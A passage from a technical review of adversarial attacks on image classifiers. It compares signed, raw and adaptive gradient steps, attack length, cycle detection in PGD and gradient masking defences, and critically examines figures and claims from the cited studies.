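A real network's loss is curved, and the attacker's best point may have some coordinates inside the cube, so experiments are needed to tell whether the sign is needed. The white-box results of 2021 could not settle the question, because the networks had no adversarial training and the attacks had almost no room for improvement. Cheng and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and nearly every untargeted attack succeeded with or without the sign. Yuan and colleagues removed the sign from an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and its success rate rose from 99.1% to 99.8%.

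In one test, targeted attacks left more room for improvement. Cheng and colleagues attacked sets of three classifiers at once, randomly resizing the image before computing each gradient. The N variant raised the average success rate from 92.2% to 96.0%. The K variant raised it to 99.0%, though its longer steps may explain part of that gain.

### Raw Gradient Descent

Yang and colleagues tested robust networks, where attacks fail more often. They also proposed a different reason why raw gradient steps are weak, which is that clipping after every update destroys the gradient's magnitude information. Their method, Raw Gradient Descent (RGD), therefore postpones the clipping. It keeps a hidden perturbation h, which may leave the ball, and a clipped copy c, which stays inside.

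1. Start with h = 0.
2. Clip h to the l_∞ ball to obtain c.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + c.
4. Add α times this gradient to h, without clipping.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps, then clip h and return the result.

The ordinary raw attack adds the gradient to c instead of h. The two methods behave identically until a coordinate passes the boundary. After that, h keeps track of how far the gradients have pushed the coordinate past the boundary, which the ordinary attack discards.

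Suppose ε = 0.1 and α = 0.4, and the first three gradients for two coordinates are (0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 0.05) and (−0.25, −0.25).

| Update | α × gradient | Clipped at every step | Hidden perturbation h | Clipped copy c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.02) | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.12) | (0.10, 0.10) |
| 3 | (−0.10, −0.10) | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.30, 0.02) | (0.10, 0.02) |

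After two updates, the first coordinate has received a total push of 0.40 and the second only 0.12. Clipping at every step leaves both at 0.10, so one reversal returns both to zero. RGD keeps the difference between the totals, so the same reversal leaves the first coordinate at the boundary and moves the second most of the way back to zero.

This memory helps if the reversal is temporary, but if the reversal is permanent, RGD responds late. The first coordinate of c would not begin to move until the sixth update, once h had fallen below 0.10. Whether the memory helps overall depends on how steady the gradients are.

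### The seven-step experiment

Yang and colleagues compared the three attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, using the CIFAR-10 test images and ε = 8/255. The last three columns give the share of pixel values at the boundary.

| Step | Accuracy, signed | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, RGD | Boundary, signed | Boundary, raw | Boundary, RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
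| 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% | 31.7% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 52.80% | 50.36% | 47.58% | 52.5% | 39.6% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% | 74.5% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 43.84% | 44.98% | 43.40% | 83.2% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

RGD starts almost ten points ahead of the signed attack and finishes 0.31 points ahead, or 31 of the 10,000 test images. The raw attack also starts ahead of the signed one, but the two are level after three steps and the signed attack is ahead by the end.

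The early rows exaggerate the effect of the sign. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each attack, choosing the one that gave the lowest robust accuracy. They also started the signed attack from a random point and the other two from the clean image. At the first step, the raw attack and RGD use the same formula, so the three-point gap between them can only come from their step sizes. This gap is about ten times RGD's final lead over the signed attack.

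The starting point matters little by the seventh step. In a separate comparison on the same network, changing it altered the final accuracy by at most 0.16 points for any attack, and RGD remained the strongest with either start.

### Distance moved and damage done

To explain why the signed attack beats the raw one, Yang and colleagues argue that larger changes to the perturbation produce larger gains in loss. Their support is a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and a squared-error loss. With G_t for the loss after t updates, c_t for the clipped perturbation, and w_1 and w_2 for the network's two sets of weights, the theorem states

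G_{t+1} − G_t ≤ (√2/2) |w_1ᵀ| |w_2| |c_{t+1} − c_t| (√G_{t+1} + √G_t)

where the bars take the absolute value of every entry. This is an upper bound. It implies that a tiny change cannot produce a large gain, but a large change may produce a small gain or even lower the loss. Because the bound uses only the absolute size of the change, it is the same for a step along the gradient and for a step directly against it.

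Yang and colleagues also infer from the last factor that a higher loss before the update leads to a larger gain. But the left side equals (√G_{t+1} − √G_t)(√G_{t+1} + √G_t), so for a positive loss the common factor cancels:

√G_{t+1} − √G_t ≤ (√2/2) |w_1ᵀ| |w_2| |c_{t+1} − c_t|

The square root of the loss is proportional to the size of the network's error. The theorem therefore limits how fast the error can grow as the input changes, and the limit does not depend on the previous loss.

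Their own measurements also count against the simple form of the argument. After three steps, the model's accuracy was almost the same under the signed and raw attacks, at 46.74% and 46.70%. Over the next four steps, the average changes per pixel value added up to 0.0158 for the signed attack and 0.0199 for the raw one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw attack moved farther but lowered accuracy by 2.16 points, compared with 3.55 for the signed attack. RGD moved 0.0088 and lowered accuracy by 2.26 points.

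The share of pixel values at the boundary does not explain the results either. After two steps, the signed attack and RGD both had 52.5% of values at the boundary, but accuracy under the two attacks differed by more than five points. By the seventh step, RGD was the stronger attack, with far fewer values at the boundary. Which coordinates move, in which direction and how far must all matter. Slow movement may still explain part of the raw attack's weakness, since many of its pixel values stayed near zero throughout.

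### Other models and longer attacks

Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison in 19 settings, using robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet. RGD lowered accuracy more than the signed attack in 17 settings and tied in the other two. The largest gap was 1.15 points and the median was 0.33. The raw attack was weaker than the signed one in 15 settings, by up to 4.92 points, but stronger in four.

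RGD beat the raw attack in all 19 settings, by between 0.08 and 5.74 points. This comparison tests the clipping rule most directly because both attacks use the raw gradient, though their step sizes differ. The results support the claim that clipping at every step harms raw gradient attacks. They also show that an l_∞ attack with a tuned step size does not need the sign. RGD consistently beats the signed attack, but usually by too little to change the assessment of a model.

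The advantage also shrinks as the attack gets longer. On the ResNet-18 with ε = 16/255, RGD was clearly stronger than the signed attack after five steps but only slightly stronger after twenty. Yang and colleagues then replaced the first two steps of a 100-step attack with RGD. The attack was Croce and Hein's variant of PGD, which adjusts its own step size. On 11 robust models, the change lowered accuracy by 0.60 to 3.03 points after two steps, but by only 0 to 0.33 points after all 100.

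The differences were much larger when Yang and colleagues used the attacks for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Across three architectures and attacks of five or ten steps, robust accuracy was 1.68 to 16.76 percentage points higher after training with RGD than with signed PGD. One ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 29.32% to 44.67%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 84.41% to 76.35%. They measured robustness only with ten-step PGD, so a stronger set of attacks might give a different ranking.

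### Rescaling each coordinate by its past gradients

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, describe the signed step as a gradient step with a separate step size for each coordinate. For any non-zero entry,

α sign(g_i) = α g_i / √(g_i²)

Each coordinate's step size is therefore α/|g_i|, which depends only on the current gradient. Tao and colleagues replace the current square with the sum of all the squares so far. If g_{t,i} is the gradient entry for coordinate i at update t, the move becomes

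α g_{t,i} / √(g_{1,i}² + … + g_{t,i}²)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is AdaGrad, a method that engineers also use to train networks. If a coordinate's first three gradient entries are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1, signed steps move it by α, α and −α, while AdaGrad moves it by α, 0.71α and −0.14α. A weak reversal thus undoes little of the earlier movement.

AdaGrad restores only part of what the sign discards. It scales each gradient entry relative only to earlier entries for the same coordinate, so a coordinate whose gradient is always 0.001 still moves as far as one whose gradient is always 0.5. RGD preserves the differences between coordinates, so the RGD experiments don't predict how well AdaGrad will work.

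Part of the motivation was theoretical, since signed gradient steps fail to converge on some simple convex problems. Tao and colleagues prove convergence for AdaMI, a related attack that uses momentum (a running combination of past gradients). Their proof assumes that the loss is concave throughout the ball, so that no local maximum is lower than the global one. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the ball is small, but a deep network's loss can have many local maxima even there. The guarantee also applies to the average of the points visited, while the algorithm returns the last one.

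Ten steps of the basic iterative method at ε = 8/255 fooled an ordinary, non-robust ResNet-34 on 99.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images. AdaGrad fooled it on 99.8%, and PGD with a random start on 98.7%. AdaGrad's advantage over the basic iterative method was clearer when Tao and colleagues attacked three non-robust networks together. The basic iterative method fooled the three networks on 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% of images, and AdaGrad's rates were 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points higher.

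### Larger gains when perturbations transfer

Unsigned steps have a clearer advantage when the attacker makes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. In the untargeted tests by Cheng and colleagues, perturbations made on Inception v3 with the basic iterative method fooled four other ImageNet classifiers on 18.9% to 29.4% of images. The N variant fooled them on 28.1% to 41.9% and the K variant on 32.7% to 48.7%. All three attacks succeeded on every image against Inception v3 itself. The N variant's steps were slightly shorter than the signed ones, so its gain must come from the direction of its steps.

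Cheng and colleagues found no clear gain from the N variant when they combined it with momentum. By the tenth step, clipping affected 15% of the values with momentum and 0.8% without it. As in the linear example, following the gradient loses its advantage once many coordinates reach the boundary.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the sign from a momentum attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose by 0.7 points on the attacked network and by 3.1 to 4.2 points on seven other networks. When they trained their scaling networks with only one classifier, the networks learned to produce the largest possible steps, which improved white-box success but sharply reduced transfer.

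Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that unsigned perturbations transfer better, but it ignores clipping and approximates the sign function as multiplication by a large constant. Multiplying by a constant does not change a step's direction, so the proof cannot show that a more accurate direction improves transfer.

RGD shows the same contrast between white-box and transfer results. Yang and colleagues made ten-step perturbations on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255. Against that network, the signed attack succeeded on 98.76% of images and RGD on 98.22%. They also tested the perturbations on a DenseNet-121, where the signed attack succeeded on 65.74% and RGD on 79.66%. The raw attack succeeded much less often, on 78.99% of images against the ResNet-50 and 43.05% against the DenseNet-121.

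AdaGrad's gains were smaller. It improved transfer over the basic iterative method by 0.1 to 0.9 points on six of the seven other networks that Tao and colleagues tested. They report a gain of 3.5 points on the seventh, a DenseNet, but that column needs checking because two of its other figures are identical to those given elsewhere for a VGG network. Adding momentum while keeping the sign raised the success rate on Inception v3 much more, from 20.6% to 36.8%. Replacing the sign in that momentum attack with AdaMI's accumulated scaling raised it only to 38.4%.

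## How many steps are needed: from the first recommendations to the counts of 2025 and 2026

Whoever runs the attack must choose how many steps to take and how long to make each one. The two choices depend on each other, because a few short steps may never reach the edge of the ball.

### How far the steps can reach

A signed step moves a coordinate by α, so T steps move it by at most Tα. An attack that starts from the clean image can therefore reach the boundary only if Tα ≥ ε. A random start may place a coordinate at one end of its range when the loss rises towards the other end, 2ε away. With uniform starts, the share of coordinates close enough to reach a given end is Tα/(2ε), rising to 100% once Tα ≥ 2ε.

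With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, four steps take a coordinate from the clean image to the boundary, and eight cross the whole range. The seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues used these settings and could move a coordinate by at most 14, so after a random start, one coordinate in eight was too far from a given end of the range to reach it.

These counts are minimums, because they assume the gradient never changes sign. Each step in the wrong direction adds two to the count, the step itself and another to undo it. The valid pixel range can shorten the distance. A pixel with the value 0 can only become brighter, so it never has to change by more than ε.

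### Ten steps that did less damage than one

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked classifiers that flag phishing pages and hostile network traffic. The inputs are rows of features, such as the length of a web address or the number of packets, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In their earlier work, ten steps of PGD had damaged a small neural network less than the single step of FGSM. Reviewers found this counterintuitive, so Rajhans and Khawarev tried five step sizes.

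The table shows their results on UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic records. Accuracy is an average over ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The middle columns apply the rule Tα ≥ ε, assuming the attack starts at the clean input.

| Attack | Farthest possible move | Non-zero budgets within reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
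| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | ε | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only at the two step sizes large enough to reach the boundary at every budget, so the anomaly came from steps that were too short.

Rajhans and Khawarev also blame the step size, but their account of the mechanism is inconsistent. They argue that at ε = 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the ball and clipping then keeps the attack from reaching the boundary, but clipping a coordinate that overshoots puts it on the boundary. They also say that at ε = 0.30 the ten steps add up to exactly ε, but they add up to 0.10, a third of ε. The attack therefore falls short at the large budgets, not the small ones. They describe the effect as specific to rescaled tabular data, although the same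 arithmetic applies to images. Their advice to set α = ε/T satisfies the rule but leaves no spare steps for a coordinate that changes direction.

The case supports Carlini and colleagues' recommendation to check whether an iterative attack does worse than a single step, which often means the iterative attack is incorrect. They suggest plotting the loss at every step and perhaps trying a smaller step size, although the attack here needed a larger one.

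### From seven steps to a thousand

Mądry and colleagues had evidence that short attacks were enough. They ran PGD from 20 random starts on each of several images, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They used 20 steps for their hardest attack on CIFAR-10 because other settings did not lower accuracy significantly further.

The MNIST attacks used steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A single run left 93.2% accuracy with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. Using 20 restarts lowered these figures to 90.4% and 89.3%. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so about 30 steps can take them across their allowed range. The later steps probably helped by correcting the direction in which some pixels were changed. Restarts helped more than longer runs, but 20 runs of 40 steps need 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for one long run.

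In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to plot an attack's success against the number of steps and to keep adding steps until the curve flattens. They noted that the number needed is generally proportional to ε/α, which agrees with the arithmetic above. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, they expected white-box attacks to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries, sometimes over 100,000, and one white-box attack needed a million steps.

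They argued for 1,000 steps over 100 because hardly any realistic attacker can compute 100 gradients but not 1,000, so a defence that fails only at step 500 has still failed. They proposed doubling the number of steps rather than setting a fixed minimum. If the success rate rises, the original attack was too short.

By 2025, according to Doldo and colleagues, 1,000 or more steps had long been the recommendation. They trace it to a guide that Nicholas Carlini published in 2018. The next table compares the settings by reach, the farthest a coordinate could move if nothing stopped it.

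| Source and setting | Steps | Step size | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 40 | ε/30 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | ε/4 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest attack | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε |
| Carlini and colleagues, upper figure | 1,000 | ε/8 | 125ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | 1,000 | ε/4 | 250ε |

The ball is only 2ε wide, so the longest attacks use nearly all their steps to change direction near the boundary. Those steps may or may not improve the attack.

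Others went back to shorter runs. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, uses 100 iterations for each run of its white-box attacks. It relies on varied attacks and automatic step sizes rather than long runs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the 2019 advice because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks.

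### Most errors come early

Doldo and colleagues ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps on 12 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking: five for ImageNet, four for CIFAR-100 and three for CIFAR-10. Each attack started at the clean image and took steps of ε/4, with ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other two datasets. It stopped at the first misclassification or after 1,000 steps.

When the attack succeeded, it usually took only a few steps. The median number of steps to first error was 3 on eleven models and 2 on the twelfth. The means ranged from 2.95 to 7.96 because a few images took many more steps. On the model with the highest mean, the attack broke about 4,000 images, so the mean would rise by five if 20 of them took nearly 1,000 steps, the limit. Doldo and colleagues say that some images need thousands of steps, although their limit was 1,000.

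According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD implementations in the popular attack libraries Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox run all the steps even if the model makes a mistake at step 3. Checking the prediction after each update and stopping at the first mistake would roughly halve the computation on some of the robust models.

A count of three steps depends on the step size as well as on the model. Three steps of ε/4 from the centre move each coordinate by at most 0.75ε. An image first misclassified at the third step therefore has an adversarial example within 75% of the budget, and if the error comes at the second step, there is one within 50%. If the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.9ε, an attack with these settings needs at least four steps to find it. With steps of ε/40, it would need at least 36. The number of steps to first error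 partly measures how close the image is to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes.

The median also cannot rank models by robustness, because it leaves out the images on which the attack fails. Doldo and colleagues again found a median of about three steps on an undefended ImageNet network. The robust models differ from that network mainly in how many images the attack succeeds on.

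### First errors as a measure of robustness

Durgule also counted the images that survived the attack. He compared three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. One was trained on clean images and the other two on adversarial images, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 respectively. For each network, he recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

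| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss followed a similar curve on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, despite the gap of nearly 60 percentage points in the last column. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. He argues that the number of steps to the first error separates the networks clearly. The clean-trained network usually made its first error at the first update, the network trained at ε = 0.1 did so at scattered steps, and the network trained at ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

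However, Durgule recorded those loss curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are expected. The large gap appears only at ε = 0.2, so the comparison mixes two budgets. It does show that a loss curve at one budget may not predict robustness at a larger one.

The same limit applies to the steps to first error. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified images survived the worst of three restarts on one adversarially trained network, and about 89% on the other. Any difference in the timing of failures between these two networks is therefore based on a few hundred images per network. The study also used only one dataset, one architecture with two convolutional layers, and a single random start for each recorded path. Its results support reporting the timing of errors alongside robust accuracy, but not replacing robust accuracy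 with either curve.

### Why a repeated point ends the search

On images that survive, the fixed-step attack often ends up moving back and forth between the same points. For example, take two pixels with ε = 8 and α = 2, and suppose the loss rises as δ gets closer to (12, 3). That point lies outside the ball, so the best allowed perturbation is (8, 3).

| Update | Signs of the gradient | δ after the step | δ after projection | Squared distance to (12, 3) |
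|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 153 |
| 1 | +, + | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 101 |
| 2 | +, + | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 65 |
| 3 | +, − | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | 37 |
| 4 | +, + | (8, 4) | (8, 4) | 17 |
| 5 | +, − | (10, 2) | (8, 2) | 17 |
| 6 | +, + | (10, 4) | (8, 4) | 17 |

The first coordinate stays at the boundary, while the second jumps over the best value, 3, at every update. After update 6, the attack is back where it was after update 4.

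From then on, the attack can only repeat itself. With the image, label, model and step size fixed, each perturbation determines the next one:

δ_{t+1} = F(δ_t)

If δ_6 = δ_4, then δ_7 = F(δ_6) = F(δ_4) = δ_5, and the attack alternates between δ_4 and δ_5 forever. It would have stopped if either point had fooled the model, so running more steps cannot make it succeed.

Doldo and colleagues turned this argument into a stopping rule. After each update, the program checks whether the model is wrong. If the model is still correct, the program looks for the new perturbation in a record of earlier ones. It stops if it finds a match and otherwise adds the new perturbation to the record. To save memory, the record holds a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation rather than every pixel value.

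The proof requires an update that depends only on the current point. Momentum breaks this condition because the update then also depends on earlier steps. A step size that changes over time, or any randomness in the attack or the model, also breaks it.

A cycle also proves only that the attack cannot succeed from this start with this step size, so the model may still not be robust. In the example, the squared distance is 16 at (8, 3) and 17 at both points of the loop. If the model errs only when that distance is below 16.5, the attack will never reach the adversarial example at (8, 3), although steps of length 1 would have found it.

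Cycles are possible because fixed-size steps can reach only a limited set of points. If the attack starts from the clean image and takes steps of ε/4, each coordinate of the perturbation can take only nine values between −ε and ε. Some point must eventually recur, but a CIFAR-10 image has 9^3072 possible points, so counting alone does not guarantee a repeat within 1,000 steps. In practice, a repeat often does occur within that limit. Doldo and colleagues found a two-point cycle after 845 steps for one image and a four-point cycle after 934 for another, both on a CIFAR-10 model that RobustBench lists as Carmon2019.

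In another two-point cycle on the same model, the cosine between successive signed gradients settled near 0.7. For two sign vectors without zeros, the cosine is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of entries with opposite signs. A value of 0.7 means that about 15% of the coordinates, or 460 of the 3,072, changed sign at every step. The other 85% kept the same sign, which is possible in a two-point cycle only if the boundary stops those coordinates from moving. This explains why Doldo and colleagues saw cycles on the boundary of the ball but none in its interior.

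### What early stopping saves

The savings from cycle detection varied widely between models. In the next table, both versions of the attack stop at the first error, so the last column shows the effect of cycle detection alone. Robust accuracy was the same with and without cycle detection. The model names are RobustBench's short labels.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean steps to first error | Mean steps on surviving images | Updates saved |
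|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 3.61 | 91 | 90.8% |
| Swin-L | 59.27% | 3.58 | 88 | 91.0% |
| XCiT-S12 | 42.70% | 3.88 | 98 | 89.9% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.03% | 3.66 | 583 | 41.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 67.52% | 3.84 | 81 | 91.8% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Improving_edm | 44.93% | 7.96 | 983 | 1.7% |
| XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 3.23 | 41 | 95.6% |
| WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 2.95 | 37 | 96.2% |
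| Improving_trades | 40.22% | 7.54 | 983 | 1.7% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Carmon2019 | 62.01% | 4.77 | 542 | 45.8% |
| XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 4.52 | 44 | 95.4% |
| R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 3.18 | 35 | 96.4% |

Cycle detection saved about 90% or more of the updates on eight models, 42% and 46% on two, and less than 2% on another two. On ConvNeXt-L, the number of updates fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. Running time fell by similar amounts on most models, and on the two with almost no savings, the extra checks made the attack at most 2% slower. In shorter attacks, limited to 100 steps, cycle detection still saved 20% to 60% in several cases.

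The two models without savings came from the same research project and have the highest mean number of steps to first error. On most of their surviving images, the attack kept reaching new points until the step limit, so late successes remained possible.

Doldo and colleagues also ran the attack on the seven CIFAR models with a limit of 500 steps, which allows the doubling test that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps broke nine more images out of 10,000 on Improving_edm, eight on Improving_trades, one on Carmon2019 and none on the other four. For the two models where the attack rarely cycled, the second 500 steps lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

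By that test, 500 fixed steps were enough for these models, but the test shows only that this attack has stopped improving. RobustBench's figures, which come from AutoAttack, differed from those of the 1,000-step attack by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the two were within one point of each other for all but one model.

The saved steps can also be used for restarts. Doldo and colleagues tested a second version that jumped to a new random point whenever it detected a cycle, with a total limit of 500 steps per image. On R18_ddpm, where surviving images had cycled after 35 steps on average, that would allow roughly 14 runs. Accuracy on that model fell from 59.61% to 59.34%. The largest drop on any model was 0.34 points, so most images that survived one start also survived the others.

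### Steps that shrink or vary

If the attack cycles because its steps cannot shrink, shorter steps near the end are the natural remedy. In the two-pixel example, halving α after update 4 would take the second coordinate from 4 to 3 and give the best allowed point. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, shrink the steps separately for each coordinate. Their method builds on the momentum m. At each update, coordinate i moves by

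α d_{t,i} m_i, where d_{t,i} = min(1/|m_i|, d_{t−1,i}) and d_{0,i} = 1

The multiplier d can fall but never rise. If a coordinate's momentum is 2, then 4, then −1, the signed attack moves it by α, α and −α. The new rule gives multipliers of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the coordinate moves by α, α and −0.25α. As with AdaGrad, a weak reversal now causes only a partial step back.

The published formulas divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries before adding it to the momentum m. For an image with thousands of pixels, this makes nearly every entry of m far smaller than 1. The multiplier would then stay at 1 and the attack would hardly move, so the reported results presumably depend on a different scaling. The convergence proof assumes a concave loss, as AdaMI's does, and requires α to shrink over time, but the experiments keep α constant.

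As motivation, Tao and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images on a ResNet-50 using the basic iterative method with ε = 16/255, then tested whether the attacks transferred to Inception v3. The success rate on Inception v3 fell from 37.1% with 2 steps to 15.5% with 20. They attribute this to overshooting and oscillation. But they normally set α = ε/T, so an attack with more steps also has shorter ones, which should overshoot less. The 20-step attack may instead have fitted the ResNet-50 too closely. Against the ResNet-50 itself, ten steps already succeeded on 99.7% of images, so the experiment cannot show whether decaying steps help a white-box attack on a robust model.

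In an earlier remedy, *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) drew a new random step size for every coordinate at every update, uniformly between 0 and 2α. The average step is still α, but the attack no longer lands on the same few values, so it does not easily get stuck between two points. Chiang and colleagues tested it on the robust networks that Mądry and colleagues had released.

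| Dataset and steps | Accuracy, fixed steps | Accuracy, random steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On MNIST, 100 steps of random size did more damage than 500 of fixed size. On CIFAR-10, random step sizes gained 1.12 points in the short attack but only 0.09 in the long one. Chiang and colleagues state that the advantage on CIFAR-10 widens with more steps, but in these figures it shrinks. Tuning the fixed step size also strengthened ordinary PGD, so some of the gain in the short attack may be achievable without randomness.

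### Fixed steps against Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD uses momentum and shortens its steps when progress stalls. Croce and Hein attributed part of its strength to avoiding cycles. Doldo and colleagues dispute this and claim that fixed-step PGD is often more powerful. They gave each attack 500 steps per image and divided Auto-PGD's steps among several random starts.

| Model | Accuracy, Auto-PGD | Accuracy, fixed steps from one start | Accuracy, fixed steps with a restart after each cycle |
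|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| Improving_trades, CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |

Fixed steps from one start beat Auto-PGD on five of the seven models. On three models the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and Auto-PGD was ahead on two of those. The claim therefore depends on the other four, where Auto-PGD left the models' accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than fixed steps did.

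These four results are hard to reconcile with RobustBench. Doldo and colleagues say that their 1,000-step results on CIFAR-10 are within 3 percentage points of RobustBench's figures, which puts RobustBench's figure for Carmon2019 between about 59% and 65%. Their Auto-PGD figure for that model is 69.35%. Both could be correct, because RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which combines Auto-PGD with other attacks, but those other attacks would have to make the model misclassify at least another 4% of the test images.

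A fault in the four Auto-PGD runs, or a mismatch in their settings, seems a likelier explanation for such a gap than a change of loss. Half of AutoAttack consists of versions of Auto-PGD with two different losses, so the loss could account for the gap, but Doldo and colleagues report only marginal differences when they tried Croce and Hein's alternative loss. Someone would need to repeat the Auto-PGD runs before the comparison could support the claim that fixed steps are often stronger, though the savings from cycle detection do not depend on that comparison.

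## When more steps do not help: misleading gradients and the stronger attacks of 2018 to 2026

An evaluator can double the number of steps to check whether an attack has stopped improving, but this doesn't show why it stopped. The attack may have come close to the highest loss in the ball, or its gradients may be pointing the wrong way. Mądry and colleagues favoured the first explanation in 2017. They argued that PGD is close to the strongest first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient. If so, a model that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack.

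### What many random starts can show

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the same images from a very large number of random starts, and the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that gradient steps cannot easily reach a much higher loss anywhere in the ball, since otherwise a few of the runs should have reached it.

As with random sampling, though, rare successes are easy to miss. If only one start in a million leads to a higher loss, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100,000 starts will.

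Losses also cluster when the same gradient fault stops every run from making progress. If the gradient is zero at every starting point, PGD never moves, and on a very confident model all the final losses are close to zero. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also cite a warning by Tashiro and colleagues that random starts with different pixels can produce nearly identical outputs, so that restarting adds little.

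The robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained held up well when others attacked it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack and finds no sign that its gradients were misleading. Most of the other defences in that study did much worse.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness for all nine, but seven relied on gradient masking. The study calls masking "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it inevitable, and describes three ways this can happen.

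Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. But a change from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the classifier's input from 0.5 to 0.6. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which keeps the rounding when computing the output but treats it as if it left the pixels unchanged when computing the gradient. This gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. Removing the rounding from both computations works far less well.

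Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network, so each gradient reflects a single random draw. The remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many draws before each step.

A signed attack has to average the gradient over random draws before taking the sign. If a pixel's gradient entry is 5 in 30% of draws and −1 in the other 70%, its average is 0.8, so the pixel should increase. An attack that takes the sign of one draw at a time moves the pixel down in 70% of its steps, for an average move of −0.4α per step, so extra steps take it farther in the wrong direction.

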